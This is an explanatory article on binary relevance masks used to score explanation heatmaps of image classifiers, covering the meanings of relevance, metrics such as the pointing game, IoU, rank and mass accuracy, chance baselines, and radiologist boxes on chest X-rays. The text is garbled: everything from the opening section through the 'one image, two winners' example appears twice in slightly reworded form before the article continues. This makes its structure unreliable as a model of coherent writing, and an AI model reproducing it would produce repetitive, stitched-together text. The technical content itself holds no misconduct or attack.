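# Ground-truth relevance masks for testing pixel-level explanations: how they are defined, how they are encoded, and where each encoding misleads

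## What a relevance mask is and how a heatmap is scored against it

A relevance mask is a reference map for testing explanations of image classifiers. It has the same height and width as its image, and it labels each pixel 1 if it is relevant to the class and 0 if it is not. The explanations being tested are heatmaps, which are arrays with one number per pixel. An algorithm computes these numbers to show how much each pixel mattered to a model's output. If the mask is right, a good heatmap has its high numbers where the mask has ones. Ground truth is a reference answer fixed independently of the methods being tested, and binary masks like this are the most common kind in the field.

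An image classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list (beagle, teapot, fire engine). The class with the highest score is the prediction. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, split such a model into a backbone, which turns pixels into features, and a head, which turns features into a class. Nobody can read off from the weights of a large network why a particular photograph came out as a beagle, and this is the gap that explanation methods try to fill. An explanation method is a procedure that computes a heatmap for a given model, image and class. Five of them recur in the benchmarks:

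- The gradient is the partial derivative of the class score with respect to a pixel's value, that is, how fast the score moves if that pixel changes a little.
- Integrated Gradients starts from a reference image, often plain black, and accumulates gradients along the path from there to the real image.
- Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and passes it back through the network layer by layer. Each neuron divides its share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed.
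- Grad-CAM takes the grids of activations in the last convolutional layer, weights each grid by its average gradient, adds them up, sets negative values to zero and stretches the coarse result to the size of the image.
- Occlusion blanks out one patch of the image at a time and records how far the model's performance drops.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) calls the methods that work backward through the network, including LRP and the gradient, "a zoo of recipes". These methods often give different heatmaps for the same model and image, and inspecting the heatmaps does not show which is correct. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a locomotive whose heatmap highlights the tracks. The network may recognise locomotives by their tracks, in which case the heatmap is accurate and reveals a flaw in the network, or the heatmap may be wrong. Deciding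 between these explanations requires a reference answer from another source.

### Relevant according to what?

"Relevant" is used in three senses, which lead to different masks. A pixel has data-based relevance if it carries information about the label in the data, regardless of any model. It has model-based relevance if the tested model's output depends on it. It is relevant by human judgement if people would point to it when asked, for example, why a picture shows a horse.

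Suppose every horse picture in a training set has a photographer's watermark in the corner, and no other picture has one. An annotator outlines the horse. A statistician who searches for label information marks both the horse and the watermark. A network trained on these pictures may use only the watermark, in which case its model-based mask is a small rectangle in the corner. A heatmap that highlights only the watermark then matches the model-based mask perfectly and scores zero against the annotator's outline. Conversely, a network can depend on an input that has no label information of its own. Such an input is called a suppressor, and it helps the network cancel noise in another input.

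Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, draw the line between the data-generating process and the behaviour of the model, and choose the model. On their view an explanation should describe how the model reaches its output even where the model relies on spurious correlations. They obtain the reference values by intervention. If $S_j$ is a set of pixels that form one component of image $x$, the importance of that component is

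$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j),$$

the class score with the component minus the score without it. On a photograph this is hard to do cleanly. Cutting out a wing leaves a hole, something has to fill the hole, and the filling may shift the score on its own account. In a synthetic scene the experimenter can render the picture again with the wing absent, which is one reason why so many of the benchmarks in this field use artificial images.

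A heatmap's agreement with people is called plausibility, and its agreement with the model is called fidelity (or faithfulness). An annotator who draws a box around a horse has never seen the network, so a match between heatmap and box shows that the explanation looks sensible to people but leaves open whether the network works that way. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), which deals with medical images, treats overlap with segmentation masks as a measure of plausibility. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) argues that scores against annotations are a proxy, because there are annotations for a target's location but none for attribution, and that even a faithful heatmap will score lower if the classifier exploits the surroundings. It therefore also reports deletion and insertion curves, which track the class score as pixels are removed or added in the order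 the heatmap ranks them. These curves need no mask, but computing them involves feeding the network images unlike anything in its training data.

The German research centre DFKI, in its online overview of evaluation metrics, lists masks from synthetic data under fidelity, provided that the data allow exactly one rationale for the label. The condition matters because the mask is derived from the data, so it shows which pixels an accurate model used only if the model could not have been accurate without them. When two separate cues each identify the class, a network can classify every image correctly using either one. DFKI acknowledges that synthetic datasets do not always meet the condition, and relays a recommendation to score only images that the model classifies correctly and with confidence. This filter removes cases where the model plainly failed to learn the task, but not cases where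 it learned the task from the unintended cue.

### Three ways to write relevance down

Once somebody has decided what counts as relevant, the decision has to become numbers. Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026), in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*, reviewed sixteen image benchmarks with synthetic ground truth and found three encodings. A binary ground truth labels each pixel important or unimportant. A relative one states only that some region should outrank another. A multivalue one gives each pixel a relevance score of its own, or at least a sign. The review's table classes twelve of the sixteen benchmarks as binary, one as relative and three as multivalue. (Its running text puts the binary ones at ten; the table and the chart beside it have twelve.)

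A graded map gives pixels more than two levels of relevance. A signed map also records whether a pixel is evidence for or against the class. A part-based ground truth assigns relevance to named object parts, such as a beak or a wing, rather than to individual pixels.

A mask's encoding largely determines which metric is used to score heatmaps against it. All twelve binary benchmarks in the review use measures of spatial overlap, the single relative one compares heatmaps across models and inputs, and the three multivalue ones use three different kinds of measure. The pattern is clear from these counts alone. The reviewers also compute an association of 0.91 between encoding and metric, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but that figure deserves little weight because there are only sixteen benchmarks and one category contains just one of them.

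A binary mask is easy to make and read, but it treats every pixel inside it alike, and its zeros don't distinguish pixels with no effect from pixels that count against the class. Whoever makes the mask must also decide where the relevant region ends. *XAI-Units* (2025), a suite of small diagnostic tests, widens the mask around each shape by 3 pixels by default, because a network that detects edges also depends on pixels just outside the shape. A mask can be inaccurate even when it was used to make the image. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a study of heatmaps for detectors of AI-made images, compared the regions given to editing tools with what the tools altered. In 37 cases, more of the change fell outside the region than inside it.

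### Four scores for a binary mask

Let the image have $N$ pixels, let $M$ be the set of $K$ pixels that the mask labels relevant, and let $r_p$ be the heatmap's value at pixel $p$.

The pointing game is the simplest test. It looks up the highest pixel of the heatmap and counts a hit if that pixel lies in $M$ and a miss otherwise. Over a set of images,

$$\text{pointing accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}.$$

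*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game, partly because it requires little processing of the heatmap. Most implementations add a tolerance. *There and Back Again* (2020) counts a hit within 15 pixels of the object. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) explains that the tolerance is needed because some methods produce coarse heatmaps, and stretching these to full size displaces the peak. The tolerance hardly matters for large objects, but it makes the target almost six times larger for a square object 20 pixels wide. The object covers 400 pixels, while the object and the 15-pixel margin around it cover about 2,300.

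The pointing game scores only one pixel of a heatmap, its maximum. *Grad-CAM* (2016) argues that this measures only precision, and adds a threshold so that a heatmap can also reject a class. A heatmap whose maximum is below the threshold counts as a rejection, which is scored as a hit if the class is absent from the image.

Intersection over union (IoU) compares regions. One picks a threshold $t$, keeps the set $B$ of pixels with $r_p \geq t$, and computes

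$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap M|}{|B \cup M|}.$$

The choice of threshold $t$ can change which heatmap scores best. Pang and Zhao (2026), in *From Formulas to Protocols*, showed this effect in image segmentation, where the arithmetic is the same. They took 300 artificial masks and made four kinds of imperfect prediction for each, among them a smoothed copy, a fainter copy and an enlarged copy. They then varied the threshold while keeping the masks and predictions the same. At 0.5, the smoothed copy ranked first, with an IoU of 0.70. At 0.25, the fainter copy ranked first, with 0.79. At 0.75, the enlarged copy ranked first, and the fainter copy scored zero because none of its pixels passed the threshold.

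One way round the threshold is to keep exactly as many pixels as the mask contains, as *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does for electrical signals. This leads straight to rank accuracy. Write $T_K$ for the $K$ highest pixels of the heatmap. Then

$$\text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|T_K \cap M|}{K}.$$

If rank accuracy is $a$, the two regions share $aK$ pixels and together cover $2K - aK$, so the size-matched IoU is $a/(2-a)$. Heatmaps for any single image therefore rank in the same order under both metrics.

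Mass accuracy does without a cut of any kind. It is the share of the heatmap's total relevance that falls inside the mask:

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{p \in M} r_p}{\sum_{p=1}^{N} r_p}.$$

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) introduced both names, though Schulz and colleagues had computed the rank fraction on bounding boxes a little earlier.

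Mass accuracy assumes that no value is negative, but many methods return negative values. If the pixels inside the mask are all positive and sum to 5, and those outside are all negative and sum to −4, the raw ratio is 5/1 = 5, which is meaningless as a share. Setting negative values to zero gives the heatmap a perfect score of 1, while taking absolute values, as *XAI-Units* does, gives 5/9, or 0.56. For colour images, methods such as the gradient return one number per colour channel, and these three numbers must be merged into one value per pixel. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* took the largest absolute value for the gradient and noted that an average would have lowered the gradient's score. The formula doesn't specify how to handle negative values or merge channels, so a paper that reports "mass accuracy" without these details leaves its measure partly undefined.

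### What a score of zero skill looks like

Take a uniform heatmap, with the same positive value $c$ at every pixel. It contains no information about anything. Its mass accuracy is

$$\frac{Kc}{Nc} = \frac{K}{N},$$

the mask's share of the image. A heatmap of independent random positive values reaches the same figure on average, in mass accuracy and in rank accuracy, and a pointing game with no tolerance gives $K/N$ for a point dropped at random. So the chance level of these tests is the area of the mask, and it changes from image to image.

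A mass accuracy of 0.65 can be a worse result than 0.35, because the score depends on the size of the mask. If the 0.65 is for a box that fills 60% of the image, the heatmap has barely beaten a uniform one, which would score 0.60. A heatmap that scores 0.35 on a mask covering 10% of the image has put 3.5 times as much relevance inside the mask as a uniform one would. An older measure, from *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), corrects for size. It divides the average relevance per pixel outside the box by the average per pixel inside it, so a uniform heatmap gets 1 whatever the size of the box, and lower values mean more concentration on the object. The ratio is 0.81 for the 60% box and 0.21 for the 10% mask. *Analyzing Classifiers* used the ratio to assess the classifier rather than the explanations, taking the heatmaps as correct and a high ratio as a sign that the classifier relies on context.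 A high ratio can therefore be evidence against either the explanation method or the classifier, depending on which one is assumed to be sound.

Published tables sometimes include a random control, which helps in judging the other scores. Schulz and colleagues restricted their test to 11,849 ImageNet photographs whose boxes covered less than a third of the image. Random heatmaps scored 0.167 on the rank fraction. Compared with that, Grad-CAM's 0.465 on the ResNet-50 network of the time was a solid result, and the plain gradient's 0.259 was a poor one.

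In a more recent table, random heatmaps score much higher, which leaves less room to improve on chance. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of video classifiers against annotated time intervals, with frames in place of pixels. Random heatmaps put 0.50 of their mass inside the interval. Integrated Gradients did no better, scoring 0.50 on all three model sizes, and Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, scored below chance. The paper's own method scored highest, at about 0.60.

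A random baseline is also easy to beat on photographs, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* included a baseline that always picks the centre of the image. On the 368 masks of *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, the best heatmap method only matched a control that favours the centre, and every other method scored below it.

### One image, two winners

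Scores from different masks are not comparable because their chance levels differ. Scores from the same mask have another problem, which a small example shows. In an image of 100 pixels, the mask covers 10. Heatmap A gives 1.0 to two of the mask pixels and 0 to all others. Heatmap B gives 1.0 to all ten mask pixels, 0.9 to ten pixels outside the mask, and 0 to the rest. The uniform heatmap gives 1.0 to every pixel.

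| Score | Heatmap A | Heatmap B | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | hit | hit | hit 1 time in 10, with random ties |
| Mass accuracy | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| IoU, threshold 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| IoU, threshold 0.95 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Rank accuracy, ties fall outside the mask | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Rank accuracy, random ties | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Heatmap A has all its mass inside the mask, so its mass accuracy is 2/2. Heatmap B has 10 units inside and 9 outside, so its mass accuracy is 10/19. At a threshold of 0.5, A keeps two of the mask's ten pixels and nothing outside it, for an intersection over union of 2/10. B keeps twenty pixels, including all ten in the mask, for an intersection over union of 10/20. Rank accuracy is the fraction of the ten highest pixels that lie in the mask. B's ten highest pixels are exactly the mask, so it scores 1.0. A has only two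 pixels above zero, so the other eight places go to pixels tied at zero, and its score depends on how the software breaks ties. If mask pixels were ranked first among the ties, A would also score 1.0. Such ties are common in practice because Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero.

Heatmap A scores much higher on mass accuracy, B scores much higher on IoU and rank accuracy, and the two tie in the pointing game. Which heatmap is better depends on the classifier. If the network uses only those two pixels, A is exactly right. If it weighs all ten equally, A misses most of the evidence, while B covers all of it but places nearly half its relevance on pixels that do not matter. The mask has the same ten ones in either case, so it cannot be used to determine which heatmap is better.

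Arras and colleagues make the same criticism of IoU, that it rewards a heatmap for covering the whole object, although a trained classifier may rely on only part of it. They hold that mass accuracy and rank accuracy avoid this problem. That is true of mass accuracy, but it seems to me too generous to rank accuracy. At least, heatmap A is a counterexample, because a heatmap can reach a rank accuracy of 1 only if every pixel in the mask is among the top $K$.

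## What a relevance mask is and how a heatmap is scored against it

A relevance mask is a reference map for testing explanations of image classifiers. It has the same height and width as its image, and it labels each pixel 1 if the pixel is relevant to the class and 0 if it is irrelevant. The explanations being tested are heatmaps, which are arrays with one number per pixel. An algorithm computes these numbers to show how much each pixel mattered to a model's output. If the mask is right, a good heatmap has its high numbers where the mask has ones. Binary masks like this are the most common kind of ground truth in the field, which is a reference answer set independently of the methods being tested.

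An image classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list (beagle, teapot, fire engine). The class with the highest score is the prediction. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, split such a model into a backbone, which turns pixels into features, and a head, which turns features into a class. Nobody can read off from the weights of a large network why a particular photograph came out as a beagle, and this is the gap that explanation methods try to fill. An explanation method is a procedure that computes a heatmap for a given model, image and class. Five of them recur in the benchmarks:

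- The gradient is the partial derivative of the class score with respect to a pixel's value, that is, how fast the score moves if that pixel changes a little.
- Integrated Gradients starts from a reference image, often plain black, and accumulates gradients along the path from there to the real image.
- Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and passes it back through the network layer by layer. Each neuron divides its share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed.
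- Grad-CAM takes the grids of activations in the last convolutional layer, weights each grid by its average gradient, adds them up, sets negative values to zero and stretches the coarse result to the size of the image.
- Occlusion blanks out one patch of the image at a time and records how far the model's performance drops.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) criticises the literature for usually presenting methods that work backward through a network, such as LRP and the gradient, as "a zoo of recipes". These recipes often give different heatmaps for the same model and image, and inspecting the heatmaps more closely does not show which is correct. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a railway locomotive whose heatmap highlights the tracks. The network may recognise locomotives by their tracks, in which case the heatmap is accurate and the fault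 lies with the network, or the heatmap may be wrong. Telling these apart requires a reference answer from another source.

### Relevant according to what?

"Relevant" has three meanings in use, and they lead to different masks. A pixel has data-based relevance if it carries information about the label in the data, whether or not any model uses it. It has model-based relevance if the tested model's output depends on it. It is relevant by human judgement if people would point to it when asked, for example, why a picture shows a horse.

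Suppose every horse picture in a training set has a photographer's watermark in the corner, and no other picture has one. An annotator outlines the horse, while a statistician looking for information about the label marks both the horse and the watermark. A network trained on these pictures may use only the watermark, in which case its model-based mask is a small rectangle in the corner. A heatmap that highlights only the watermark then matches the model-based mask perfectly but scores zero against the annotator's outline. A network may also use an input that the statistician would not mark. Such an input, called a suppressor, contains no information about the label by itself but helps the network cancel noise in another input.

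Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, draw the line between the data-generating process and the behaviour of the model, and choose the model. On their view an explanation should describe how the model reaches its output even where the model relies on spurious correlations. They obtain the reference values by intervention. If $S_j$ is a set of pixels that form one component of image $x$, the importance of that component is

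$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j),$$

the class score with the component minus the score without it. On a photograph this is hard to do cleanly. Cutting out a wing leaves a hole, something has to fill the hole, and the filling may shift the score on its own account. In a synthetic scene the experimenter can render the picture again with the wing absent, which is one reason why so many of the benchmarks in this field use artificial images.

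Plausibility is a heatmap's agreement with people's judgement, and fidelity (or faithfulness) is its agreement with the model. An annotator who draws a box round a horse has never seen the network, so a match between heatmap and box shows that the explanation looks sensible to people but does not show whether the network works that way. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), which deals with medical images, accordingly treats overlap with segmentation masks as a measure of plausibility. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that annotations exist for a target's location but not for attribution, so scores against them are a proxy, and even a faithful heatmap will score lower if the classifier uses the target's surroundings. The paper therefore also reports deletion and insertion curves, which track the class score as pixels are removed or added in the order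 of the heatmap. These curves need no mask, but they require feeding the network images unlike anything in its training data.

The German research centre DFKI, in its online overview of evaluation metrics, classifies masks from synthetic data under fidelity, provided that the data admit exactly one rationale for the label. This tacitly assumes that an accurate model must have used the intended pixels, because the mask is derived from the data and not from the model. When two separate cues each identify the class, a network can classify every image correctly using either one. DFKI acknowledges that synthetic datasets do not always meet the condition, and passes on a recommendation to score only images that the model classifies correctly and with confidence. This filter removes cases where the model plainly failed to learn the task, but not cases where it learned the task from the unintended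 cue.

### Three ways to write relevance down

Once somebody has decided what counts as relevant, the decision has to become numbers. Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026), in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*, reviewed sixteen image benchmarks with synthetic ground truth and found three encodings. A binary ground truth labels each pixel important or unimportant. A relative one states only that some region should outrank another. A multivalue one gives each pixel a relevance score of its own, or at least a sign. The review's table classes twelve of the sixteen benchmarks as binary, one as relative and three as multivalue. (Its running text puts the binary ones at ten; the table and the accompanying chart have twelve.)

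A graded map gives pixels more than two levels of relevance. A signed map also records whether a pixel is evidence for or against the class. A part-based ground truth assigns relevance to named object parts, such as a beak or a wing, rather than to individual pixels.

A benchmark's mask encoding largely determines its metric. In the review, all twelve binary benchmarks measure spatial overlap, the single relative one compares heatmaps across models and inputs, and the three multivalue ones each use a different kind of measure. The reviewers compute an association of 0.91 between encoding and metric, where 1 is perfect. The pattern is clear without that figure, which deserves little weight because it rests on sixteen benchmarks, only one of which is relative.

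A binary mask is easy to make and read, but it treats every pixel inside it alike and gives zero both to pixels with no effect and to pixels that count against the class. Whoever makes the mask must also decide where the relevant region stops. *XAI-Units* (2025), a suite of small diagnostic tests, widens the mask around each shape by an adjustable contour, 3 pixels by default, because a network that detects edges also depends on pixels just outside the shape. A mask can be inaccurate even when it specified where to edit the image. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a study of heatmaps for detectors of AI-made images, compared the region that editing tools were instructed to change with what they altered. In 37 cases, more of the change fell outside the region than inside it.

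### Four scores for a binary mask

Let the image have $N$ pixels, of which the mask labels $K$ relevant. Let $M$ be the set of these $K$ pixels, and let $r_p$ be the heatmap's value at pixel $p$.

The pointing game is the simplest test. One looks up the highest pixel of the heatmap and counts a hit if that pixel lies in $M$ and a miss otherwise. Over a set of images,

$$\text{pointing accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}.$$

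*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game, partly because it needs so little processing of the heatmap. Later users often add a tolerance. *There and Back Again* (2020) counts a peak within 15 pixels of the object as a hit. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) explains that some methods produce coarse heatmaps, and stretching them to full size displaces the peak. The tolerance hardly matters for large objects, but for a square object 20 pixels wide, a 15-pixel tolerance enlarges the target almost sixfold, from 400 pixels to about 2,300.

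The pointing game uses only one pixel of a heatmap, its maximum. *Grad-CAM* (2016) argues that this measures only precision, and adds an option to decline to point. A heatmap declines if its maximum is below a threshold, and this counts as a hit if the class is absent from the image.

Intersection over union (IoU) compares regions. One picks a threshold $t$, keeps the set $B$ of pixels with $r_p \geq t$, and computes

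$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap M|}{|B \cup M|}.$$

The weakness of this score is that the choice of $t$ can change which heatmap ranks first. Pang and Zhao (2026), in *From Formulas to Protocols*, ran a controlled test on image segmentation, where the arithmetic is the same. They took 300 artificial masks and made four kinds of imperfect prediction for each, including a smoothed copy, a fainter copy and an enlarged copy. With the same masks and predictions, the smoothed copy ranked first at a threshold of 0.5, with an IoU of 0.70, and the fainter copy ranked first at 0.25, with 0.79. At 0.75 the enlarged copy ranked first, and the fainter copy scored zero because none of its pixels reached the threshold.

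One way round the threshold is to keep exactly as many pixels as the mask contains, as *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does for electrical signals. This leads straight to rank accuracy. Write $T_K$ for the $K$ highest pixels of the heatmap. Then

$$\text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|T_K \cap M|}{K}.$$

If rank accuracy is $a$, the two regions share $aK$ pixels and together cover $2K - aK$, so the size-matched IoU is $a/(2-a)$. Ranking heatmaps by either score gives the same order on any single image.

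Mass accuracy does without a cut of any kind. It is the share of the heatmap's total relevance that falls inside the mask:

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{p \in M} r_p}{\sum_{p=1}^{N} r_p}.$$

Both names come from *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020), though Schulz and colleagues had computed the rank fraction on bounding boxes a little earlier.

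Mass accuracy assumes that no value is negative, but many methods return negative values. Suppose the values inside the mask are all positive and sum to 5, while those outside are all negative and sum to −4. The raw ratio is 5/(5 − 4) = 5, which is meaningless as a share. Setting negative values to zero gives a perfect score of 1, while taking absolute values, as *XAI-Units* does, gives 5/9, or about 0.56. Methods such as the gradient also return three numbers per pixel, one for each colour channel, which must be merged into one. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* took the largest absolute value for the gradient and noted that an average would have lowered the gradient's score. The formula for mass accuracy doesn't specify how to handle negative values or merge channels, so readers can't tell how a score was computed unless the paper states both choices.

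### What a score without skill looks like

Take a uniform heatmap, with the same positive value $c$ at every pixel. It contains no information about anything. Its mass accuracy is

$$\frac{Kc}{Nc} = \frac{K}{N},$$

the mask's share of the image. A heatmap of independent random positive values reaches the same figure on average, in mass accuracy and in rank accuracy, and a pointing game with no tolerance gives $K/N$ for a point that lands at random. So the chance level of these tests is the area of the mask, and it changes from image to image.

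A mass accuracy of 0.65 may therefore be worse than one of 0.35. If the 0.65 is for a box that fills 60% of the picture, the heatmap is barely better than a uniform one, which would score 0.60. If the 0.35 is for a mask that covers 10%, the heatmap has put 3.5 times as much relevance in the right place as a uniform one would. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) uses an older measure that corrects for size by dividing the average relevance per pixel outside the box by the average per pixel inside it. A uniform heatmap gets 1 whatever the size of the box, and lower values mean more concentration on the object. The 60% box gives a ratio of 0.81 and the 10% mask gives 0.21. The paper uses the ratio to assess the classifier rather than the explanations. It assumes the heatmaps are right and treats a high ratio as a sign that the classifier relies on context. The same ratio can thus count as evidence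 against the explanation method or against the classifier, depending on which is assumed to be sound.

Some published tables include a random control, which helps readers judge the other scores. Schulz and colleagues restricted their test to 11,849 ImageNet photographs whose bounding boxes covered less than a third of the image. Random heatmaps scored 0.167 on the rank fraction, so Grad-CAM's 0.465 on the ResNet-50 network was a solid result and the plain gradient's 0.259 was a poor one.

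A more recent table leaves much less room to score above chance. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of video classifiers against annotated time intervals, with frames in place of pixels. Random heatmaps put 0.50 of their mass inside the interval. Integrated Gradients also scored 0.50 on all three model sizes, and Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, scored below chance. The paper's own method scored highest, at about 0.60.

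A random baseline is also easy to beat on photographs, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* included a baseline that always points at the centre of the image, and newer methods can still fail to beat it. On the 368 masks of *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, the best heatmap method only matched a control that favours the centre.

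### One image, two winners

Scores from different masks can't be compared directly because their chance levels differ. Scores from the same mask have a further problem, which can be shown with a 100-pixel image and a 10-pixel mask. Heatmap A gives 1.0 to two of the mask pixels and 0 to all others. Heatmap B gives 1.0 to all ten mask pixels, 0.9 to ten pixels outside the mask, and 0 to the rest. The uniform heatmap gives 1.0 to every pixel.

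| Score | Heatmap A | Heatmap B | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | hit | hit | hit 1 time in 10, with random ties |
| Mass accuracy | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| IoU, threshold 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| IoU, threshold 0.95 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Rank accuracy, ties fall outside the mask | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Rank accuracy, random ties | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Heatmap A has all its mass in the mask, so its mass accuracy is 2/2. Heatmap B has 10 units inside the mask and 9 outside, so its mass accuracy is 10/19. At a threshold of 0.5, A keeps two of the mask's ten pixels and nothing else, so its intersection over union is 2/10. B keeps twenty pixels, including all ten in the mask, so it scores 10/20. Rank accuracy is the fraction of the ten highest pixels that lie in the mask. B's ten highest pixels are exactly the mask, so B scores 1.0. A has only two pixels above zero, so the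 other eight places go to pixels tied at zero, and its score depends on how the software breaks ties. If the tie-breaking favours the mask, A also scores 1.0. Such ties occur in practice because Grad-CAM sets all negative values to zero.

A scores much higher on mass accuracy, B scores much higher on IoU and rank accuracy, and they tie on the pointing game. Which heatmap is better depends on the classifier. If the network uses only the two pixels A highlights, A is exactly right. If it weighs all ten equally, A misses most of the evidence, while B finds all of it but places nearly half its relevance on pixels that do not matter. The mask has the same ten ones in either case, so it cannot be used to determine which heatmap is better.

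Arras and colleagues make this same criticism of IoU, which rewards a heatmap for covering the whole object even though a trained classifier may rely on only part of it. Mass accuracy avoids this defect, as they claim, but rank accuracy does not, although they claim that too. Heatmap A is the counterexample, since a heatmap reaches a rank accuracy of 1 only if every pixel in the mask is among its top $K$ pixels.

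The reversal also happens with real heatmaps. On ResNet-50, Schulz and colleagues found that the plain gradient ranked last among the explanation methods by the rank fraction but first by mass, because a few pixels with extreme values dominated the sum, so they set the mass score aside. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* instead caps values at the 99.9th percentile, which affects about 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 image.

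In the video tests of Trędowicz and colleagues, a variant of LRP put 0.557 of its mass inside the interval on the largest model, compared with 0.500 for random heatmaps. But its highest-scoring frame fell inside the interval less often, at a rate of 0.470 compared with 0.520 for random heatmaps. This second gap may be noise, because the hit rate for random heatmaps ranged from 0.443 to 0.520 across the three models even though these heatmaps don't depend on the model. Counting a single peak per clip is evidently unreliable.

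In their review, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found that different benchmarks rank different explanation methods highest, which they attribute to differences in models, datasets and task design. But some of the twelve binary benchmarks score heatmaps by IoU, some by the top $K$ pixels and some by mass, so the metric alone may explain part of the disagreement.

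## Regions marked by people: boxes, outlines and averaged attention maps

All sixteen benchmarks in that review use artificial images. For photographs and medical scans, researchers usually ask people to mark the relevant region instead. An annotator may draw a rectangle around an object (a bounding box), trace its outline, or circle the parts that seem to matter. Researchers then make choices about how to turn these marks into scores, often without stating them in their papers. A recent study of chest X-rays measured how much those choices matter.

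### Disease boxes on chest X-rays

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, released 108,948 chest X-rays with labels for eight diseases. The enlarged version, ChestX-ray14, has 112,120 images and fourteen findings, such as effusion (fluid around the lung) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). The labels come from text-mining software that searched radiologists' reports. Drawing boxes on every image was impractical, so Wang and colleagues chose 200 examples of each of the eight diseases. A radiologist was shown each image with the name of the disease and boxed only that disease. The released file has 984 boxes on 880 images.

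The radiologist was thus looking for something the software had already reported. But on a separate set of reports with human labels, about a quarter of the software's positive labels for masses and infiltrations were wrong. A single radiologist drew each box, so the file doesn't show where a second reader would have disagreed.

Researchers train a network on the image labels alone, then use the boxes to test whether its heatmaps find the disease. This task is called weakly supervised localisation. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, took the usual procedure apart. For one image and one finding it goes as follows:

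1. An explanation method produces a grid of 7 by 7 values, and the software stretches it to the size of the network's input, 224 by 224 pixels.
2. The software rescales the values so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
3. It keeps the pixels above a threshold, by convention 0.5.
4. These pixels may form several separate patches. It keeps the largest patch and discards the others.
5. It draws the smallest upright rectangle that contains this patch.
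6. It computes the IoU of this rectangle with the radiologist's box, and counts a hit if the IoU reaches a fixed standard.

Accuracy is the share of the 984 boxes that count as hits. Much of the comparison uses an IoU threshold of 0.1, which is lenient. A radiologist's box typically covers 8.2% of the image, roughly a square of 64 by 64 pixels. A predicted square of 156 by 156 pixels that contains the whole box has almost six times its area, so the IoU is 4,096/24,336, or 0.17. That counts as a hit at 0.1 but not at 0.25. At a threshold of 0.75, no method Qiu tried had an accuracy above 0.025.

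### The threshold and the box rule

Qiu compared class activation mapping (CAM), Grad-CAM and Qiu's own method, PACE. CAM weights the last layer's activation grids by the classifier's own weights. Grad-CAM was developed from CAM and uses gradients instead. PACE multiplies the CAM heatmap by a map of how unusual each patch looks compared with the same patch in 1,000 other X-rays. A separate network, trained without disease labels, produces that second map.

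The table gives results for one classifier, DenseNet-121, at an IoU threshold of 0.1. Some rows give accuracy pooled over all 984 boxes and others give the average over the eight findings, so the two kinds of accuracy differ slightly.

| Measurement | CAM | Grad-CAM | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all boxes, threshold 0.5 | 0.527 | 0.569 | 0.636 |
| Median area of predicted box, relative to the radiologist's | 5.92 | 2.80 | 1.40 |
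| Change in accuracy across three box rules | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.216 |
| Accuracy averaged over findings | 0.484 | 0.533 | 0.598 |
| The same for the best position-only box | 0.371 | 0.363 | 0.325 |
| Findings on which the method beats that box | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Correlation with an occlusion test of the classifier | 0.223 | 0.205 | 0.154 |

Changing the threshold in step 3 changes these accuracies substantially, although the heatmaps stay the same. CAM's accuracy ranges from 0.352 to 0.588, a spread of 0.236, and PACE's ranges from 0.083 to 0.636, a spread of 0.553. Both spreads are larger than PACE's 0.108 lead over CAM at the conventional threshold.

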